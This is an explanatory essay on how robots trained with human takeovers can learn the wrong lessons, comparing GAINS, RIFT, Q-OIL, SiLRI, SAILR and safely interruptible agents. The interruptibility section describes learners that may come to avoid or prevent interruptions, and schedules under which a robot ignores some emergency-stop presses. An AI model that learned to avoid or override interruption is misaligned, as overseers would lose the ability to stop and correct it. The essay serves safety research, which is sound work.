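Zhang and colleagues found that the same person watching the same video more than once steps in at different moments, and they designed GAINS to learn from such inconsistent signals. For each action, its critic learns 25 *quantiles*, values that divide the possible returns from worst to best, whereas an ordinary critic learns only the average return. If a doorway sometimes leads to a takeover and sometimes to success, the quantiles reflect both outcomes.

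To choose an action, the robot samples several candidates from its policy and averages only the lower quantiles of each, up to a threshold τ. It then takes the candidate with the best average. With τ = 0.5, for example, it considers the worst half of the outcomes. This pessimism could make the robot more cautious at the doorway. With a reward of R for success and a penalty of C for a takeover that ends the run, entering has a positive score only if the takeover rate is below

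τR/(R + C)

The new break-even rate is the earlier one multiplied by τ. GAINS uses a reward of 10 and a penalty of 1, so the rate is 91 percent if the robot considers all outcomes, 45 percent with τ = 0.5 and 9 percent with τ = 0.1. A robot whose supervisor stops 20 percent of entries would go in with τ = 0.5 but stay out with τ = 0.1.

In the experiments, removing the pessimistic choice on a task of pushing boxes to their targets lowered success by 13.4 percent and added 28 safety violations on average. But the very pessimistic setting of 0.1 slowed learning on a task of picking up a cube. After 4,000 training steps, its success rate was 10 percent lower than with a setting of 0.7, although it eventually caught up. Zhang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the task.

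The critic's training loss produced more caution than the pessimism did. The usual loss for such critics caps the effect of large errors, so an error of 10 changes the estimate no more than an error of 1. A success worth 10 then affects the critic little more than a takeover worth −1. Zhang and colleagues raised the cap to 10. When they restored the usual cap, safety violations fell, but success also fell by 30.7 percent because the policy became too conservative to make enough progress.

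The success reward also matters. Zhang and colleagues used the original rule by Luo and colleagues, which has no such reward, to train a robot to open a cabinet, and performance declined rapidly after about 3,000 steps. They attribute the decline to the robot learning mainly to avoid takeovers.

GAINS does not assume that takeovers are late, but it was designed for scattered timing, not for a supervisor who is early at the same place every time. Its critic can learn that the doorway usually leads to success and sometimes to a takeover, but it can't distinguish the necessary takeovers from the unnecessary ones.

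## Corrections that add other evidence about the task

A log of takeovers isn't enough to tell whether the doorway was dangerous or the supervisor was nervous. Other evidence can help, such as what the robot learned before anybody supervised it, a reward for finishing the task, or a new test of the doorway. Each remedy below uses this evidence alongside the takeovers or instead of them, and each sacrifices some safety.

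### Staying close to the prior policy

The robot's prior policy goes through the doorway, which is some evidence that the task requires it. RIFT, the method that Pronovost and colleagues propose, uses this evidence by charging the policy for departing from the prior policy as well as for takeovers. It looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(sₜ) ) ]

where φ(s, a) is the chance of a takeover after action a in state s, and ω sets how much departures matter. D(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in state s:

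D(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) )

Here π₀ is the prior policy. D is zero when the new policy chooses each action as often as the prior policy does, and it grows when the new policy favours actions that the prior policy rarely takes.

Maximizing this objective is equivalent to giving the robot a reward of ω log π₀(a | s) for each action, in addition to the takeover penalty and a bonus for unpredictability. The prior policy therefore serves as a task reward. Engineers can train it by imitation alone, without knowing which reward it would be best for.

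At the doorway, this penalizes waiting heavily. Suppose the prior policy goes forward in 90 percent of steps there and waits in 10 percent. A policy that always waits has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, at every step. With a discount of 0.99, its total penalty is about 230ω. A robot that follows the prior policy has no divergence penalty. If a takeover has a penalty of 1 and the nervous supervisor stops 20 percent of entries, the robot's average penalty is 0.20. Waiting forever has a lower penalty only if ω is below about 0.0009. Without the divergence penalty, waiting would be better than entering at any takeover rate above zero.

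Pronovost and colleagues used an ω of 0.001 for the moon lander, but the right value depends on how strongly the prior policy prefers its own actions, so it can't be carried over to the doorway. They found near-optimal results across values of ω that varied by a factor of 10 to 100. The best ω was smaller when the supervisor's stops revealed more about the task.

RIFT landed successfully in 99 to 100 percent of tests at every tested delay, up to 64 steps, while the RLIF policies almost never landed once the delay reached 32 steps. RIFT also performed well when the supervisor made random errors. As before, the error levels in the table are the chance of at least one false stop in a typical run, or the chance of missing any given bad action.

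| Error level | RIFT's success rate with false stops | RIFT's success rate with missed stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
| 0.98 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 ± 0.17 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |

RIFT's average score was well above RLIF's at every level of false stops except the highest, where RIFT did no better than RLIF, which scored 0.59 ± 0.24.

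These false stops came at random, so they are weak evidence about a supervisor who is nervous about one place. In a test closer to that case, the stop region overlapped with the expert's own descent. RIFT learned a slower approach that avoided the stops, and when a landing attempt failed, some policies circled round and tried again, which neither the expert nor the prior policy had done. A robot could likewise slow down if the supervisor disliked its speed in the doorway. If the supervisor disliked the doorway itself, slowing down would not help, and the outcome would depend on ω.

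RIFT needs a prior policy that contains some knowledge of the task. If the prior policy chooses every action equally often, log π₀ is the same for all of them, and RIFT reduces to RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy on takeovers alone. It preferred some actions, but only because those actions avoided stops, so staying close to it gave the learner no new incentive to land. In the doorway example, if the prior policy already waits in the room, RIFT would keep the robot there.

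The robot also keeps the prior policy's faults unless a takeover corrects them, which can make it unsafe. In the lander experiments, some supervisors watched only for sideways errors, and RIFT's failures under those supervisors were crashes into the ground. The nervous supervisor also leaves a fault uncorrected, by stopping every dangerous pass before the turn begins. The log then contains no bad turns, so the robot goes through the doorway and turns exactly as it did before, and it hits the shelf in two passes out of 100 once the supervisor leaves.

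### Treating a takeover as a cut in the recording

RIFT also depends on treating an emergency stop as a cut in the recording rather than the true end of the run. With a takeover penalty of C and no task reward on that step, this makes the critic's target −C + γV(s′) instead of −C, where s′ is the next state. Pronovost and colleagues recommend this because an emergency stop doesn't change how the world works, an assumption their proofs rely on.

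The doorway example shows how much the change helps when the penalty is large. With the nervous supervisor's takeovers recorded as endings, entering has a learned value of −1.20. With takeovers as cuts, the critic estimates from the 80 uninterrupted passes that a robot in the doorway can still expect a reward of 1. Each stopped pass is then worth −10 + 1 = −9, and the average is

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × (−9) = −1.00

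The robot still stays in the room, because the cut stops counting the future reward lost to a takeover but still counts the penalty, C. For a goal worth R and a takeover rate of q, entering is now worth R − qC, which is positive if q is below R/C. That threshold is 10 percent in this example, compared with about 9 percent before. At a takeover rate of 20 percent, the robot would enter if the penalty were below 5, compared with 4 before.

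The cut also requires a reliable value for s′. In this example, the critic can learn that value from 80 uninterrupted passes. If the supervisor stopped every pass, no run would continue from s′, and the critic would have to estimate the value from similar-looking states.

That guess can make the robot less safe. Suppose a supervisor stops every bad turn just before the robot hits the shelf. The critic gets no data on collisions, so it may value the last state before the shelf like any other stretch of corridor. The penalty is then the only signal that the turn was bad. A designer who treats takeovers as cuts and also removes the penalty would leave the robot with no training signal to correct the turn. A real collision that disables the robot should still count as an ending.

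### Rewarding the task and separating the critics

A reward for reaching the goal gives the robot a reason to use the doorway, but a single critic can mix that reward with signals about takeovers. Q-OIL, the method by Teegavarapu and colleagues, keeps them apart. It gives a bonus b for each step that a person drives, to encourage the robot to explore what people do, and it trains two critics with different targets:

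- task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)
- optimistic critic: r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

In both targets, r is the task reward and a′ is an action the robot's current policy would choose next. The policy learns from the optimistic critic, with a small extra term for imitating the person's actions. Since both targets take the value of the next state from the task critic, the bonus raises the value of the step where it is given but not the values of earlier steps.

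With a single critic, the robot would learn to seek takeovers, because the bonus would raise the value of the steps before them. Suppose the nervous supervisor takes over at step 22 and drives for ten steps with a bonus of 0.5 per step. With a discount of 0.95, step 21 would gain 0.5 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰), or about 3.8, far more than the goal's value of 1. Two critics prevent this because step 21 then gains nothing from the bonus.

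Teegavarapu and colleagues showed the problem on a 20-by-20 grid with a programmed supervisor that made mistakes. A single critic spread the bonus over all the squares the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck. With separate critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal and the learner reached it. In larger simulations, Q-OIL's success rate was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with a single critic failed with bonuses near the top of that range.

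Q-OIL also worked outside simulation. On a task where two robot arms put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, it succeeded in half of its attempts after 17 takeovers in training. A comparison method without the bonus succeeded in none after 36 takeovers. These results support using human corrections as suggestions, but none of the experiments used the separation to contain a penalty.

Suppose a designer did so by replacing the bonus with a penalty of 10 on the step before each takeover. The policy would learn from a critic with the target

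r − Ce + γQ_task(s′, a′)

where C is the penalty and e is 1 for the step before a takeover and 0 for every other step.

When the nervous supervisor takes over at step 22, the penalty falls on step 21, where the robot enters the doorway. It doesn't directly affect the approach in steps 1 to 20. But entering still brings an average penalty of 0.20 × 10 = 2, and the goal is worth only 1, so the robot crosses the room and stops at the threshold. The separation works for Q-OIL's bonus, which is attached to the right steps, but it can't correct a penalty that was on the wrong step from the start.

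The approach to the doorway can also lose value indirectly. The task critic estimates what the current policy will earn, so once that policy stops entering the doorway, crossing the room no longer leads to the goal and its task value falls from 1 towards 0. Teegavarapu and colleagues add that the network spreads the bonus to similar steps, and a penalty could spread to other doorways in the same way.

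Separate critics would help more when the supervisor takes over late. If the takeover comes at step 34, the penalty stays on step 33 and the passage through the doorway keeps its value. But step 31, where the bad turn begins, isn't penalized either, which makes the robot less safe. It learns to avoid only the last part of the turn, when it may be too late to miss the shelf.

A designer can also drop the penalty and use takeovers only as examples of what to do. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, give the robot 10 for completing the task and −0.05 for every other step. Waiting in the room therefore costs a little at each step, and a takeover costs nothing extra. Their method, SiLRI, decides state by state how closely to copy people. It fits a normal distribution to the human actions in each state and trains the policy on the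 loss

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ] / (λ(s) + 1)

where π(s) is the robot's action, β(s) is the average human action and λ(s) is a learned weight. The weight grows when the robot strays further from the human average than the spread of human actions allows, and shrinks otherwise. Where people act consistently, the robot copies them closely. Where they vary, it relies more on the task reward.

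On a real robot hanging a decorative knot on a hook, SiLRI reached a stable success rate of 100 percent after 60 minutes. HG-DAgger, which only copies corrections, fell to 40 percent as clumsy corrections accumulated in its data. In a bin-closing task, SiLRI without the copying term learned about as well as the full version but took roughly 13 minutes longer. A task reward can therefore be enough without copying corrections, at least for a short task with demonstrations to start from.

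Consistency may be an unreliable guide when the supervisor is nervous, though. If the supervisor brakes the same way at every doorway, their actions there vary little, so SiLRI keeps the robot's actions close to braking. Zhao and colleagues found that very frequent takeovers slowed training, so they gave their operators a written procedure for when to step in. It is therefore unclear from their study how serious the effect of a nervous supervisor would be.

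Dropping the penalty creates its own safety risk, because the critic can then reward a mistake that a person corrected. PACT was designed to prevent this error.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

The remedies so far change how much the robot learns from takeovers. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), ask how a robot could learn its task as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their example, which resembles the doorway, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions make outdoor work look less rewarding, so the robot has more reason to stay inside, although its designer wanted the boxes fetched.

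Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. When someone presses the button, the robot follows a different policy for a while, such as halting or backing away. Whether this affects what the robot learns depends on the update rule, and they compare two standard ones. Q-learning, the update described earlier, uses the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took next, even if somebody forced it.

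In the doorway, continuing to the goal is worth 1, and a forced halt is worth 0. If the nervous supervisor halts 20 percent of passes and there is no takeover penalty, Sarsa gives entering a value of 0.80. Q-learning gives it a value of 1, because halting is never the best action there. If a detour is worth 0.9, a robot trained with Sarsa would take it, while one trained with Q-learning would use the doorway.

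Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop its policy from becoming, in the long run, the best one for a world without them. They prove this for Q-learning under several conditions:

- The reward describes the task correctly.
- The world has finitely many states, and the robot can get from any of them to any other.
- The robot goes on trying every action in every state, however long it learns.
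- The chance that a press of the button takes effect stays below 100 percent, although it may approach 100 percent over time.

The first condition rules out most of the training rules in earlier sections. A takeover penalty is part of the reward, so Q-learning would learn to avoid takeovers as part of the task. The method prevents the policy from learning to avoid the doorway only if the designer removes the penalty.

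The last condition keeps the robot exploring. If a supervisor stopped every entry, the robot would never find out what is beyond the doorway. One schedule that satisfies the proof lets the button work with probability 1 − 1/log t at step t. After a million steps, or about 28 hours at ten steps a second, the robot would still ignore 7 percent of presses, which few people would accept in an emergency stop. With a supervisor who stops only 20 percent of entries, the robot already gets through often enough, so the button could always work there. But the robot would still have to ignore some presses wherever a supervisor always steps in, including in front of the shelf.

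*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the result to any process that changes a robot's actions. It shows that Q-learning ignores such changes, and so do rules that take the next action from the robot's current policy instead of from the log. The algorithm that Luo and colleagues used is one of these, so by this analysis forced actions alone wouldn't teach their robot to avoid the doorway, and the penalty was what lowered the doorway's learned value. By contrast, methods that judge a policy only by its total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt to interruptions and may learn to prevent them.

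Yudkowsky's short entry *Interruptibility* (2017) describes the idea roughly as updating after an interruption as if the robot had received the reward it expected. Treating a takeover as a cut has the same effect when the penalty is zero, because γV(s′) stands in for the reward the robot would have gone on to earn.

Learning this way discards the information in the takeovers, including the justified ones. The doorway can look safer than it is because the log contains no collisions, as also happens under the rule that gives takeovers no outcome label. Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee covers this case only in the long run, when a robot that keeps trying every action will have hit the shelf often enough to learn about it.

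Langlois and Everitt point out another drawback. A learner that ignores changes to its actions will also ignore changes caused by damage. If a worn motor makes the robot turn less sharply than it intends, the robot will plan as if it could still make the sharp turn, and it won't learn to protect the motor from further wear.

### Testing the doorway again

All these methods estimate the danger of the doorway from runs that somebody interrupted. Researchers can measure the danger directly by letting the robot continue. A robot that has learned to stay in the room won't return to the doorway by itself (the hot stove effect), so researchers have to place it there.

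In a simulator, they can restore the state at each of the 20 takeovers and run the policy on without a supervisor. If two of the 20 runs end in a collision, a stopped pass is worth

0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 10 = −0.10

They can put this value into the training data in place of the −10. Entering is then worth 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × (−0.10) = 0.78, its true value, and the robot goes in. The necessary takeovers still count, because their replays end in collisions. The correction also takes effect at once, even before new safe passes outnumber the old takeovers in the log.

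Simulated collisions harm nobody, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is. If the simulator leaves out the shelf or lets the robot turn more sharply than it really can, a dangerous doorway will pass the test. The test also applies to only one version of the policy, so researchers would need to repeat it whenever further training changed how the robot turns.

Testing on the real robot avoids these errors but risks collisions. With these rewards, the robot should enter if it would hit the shelf in fewer than one pass in 11. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 32 passes in a row without a collision. A robot that hits the shelf in 2 percent of passes has about a 48 percent chance of at least one collision in 32 passes, so even a robot that should enter could easily damage something during the test.

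Close supervision reduces this risk if the supervisor waits for the bad turn to begin and the researchers count each bad turn as a failure. However, the collision comes at step 40, less than a second after the turn begins at step 31, and the operator in the Sirius study took about two seconds to respond. The researchers would have to run the robot at less than half speed, which might change how it turns, or pad the shelf.

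An automatic supervisor can step in faster, and researchers can revise its rule as evidence comes in. SAILR, the method by Wagener and colleagues, can optionally use new data after each round of training to improve Q̄, its estimate of how dangerous an action is. The supervisor compares Q̄ for the robot's action with Q̄ for the backup policy's action. If the data show that robots usually get through the doorway safely, the estimated danger of entering falls and the supervisor stops intervening there. Improving Q̄ also tightens the method's limit on how much reward the robot can lose.

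Wagener and colleagues prove that a rule based on the exact danger under the safest possible backup policy lets the robot explore at least as much as any equally safe rule in their family. They also show that the program can combine several cautious supervisors by using the lowest of their danger estimates for each action. The safety guarantee still holds if each estimate is pessimistic enough to satisfy the conditions of the proof. A calm supervisor whose estimates met those conditions could then overrule a nervous one at the doorway.

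In simulations, supervision made exploration much safer. One task rewarded a robot for driving fast around a circle that extended beyond the area where it was allowed to go, and the backup policy braked. SAILR had fewer safety violations and earned more reward than the established methods, even when its model of the robot was somewhat wrong.

Revising the rule is risky because a mistake weakens the supervisor as well as the policy. The guarantee limits the chance of an unsafe outcome, but errors in the danger estimates, Q̄, raise that limit. In the worst case, with a discount of 0.99, an error of 0.001 raises it by about 20 percentage points. This is a good reason to relax a supervisor slowly and to test the doorway again after each change. A human supervisor has no formula to revise, but showing the person how the robot did in the tests might have the same effect.
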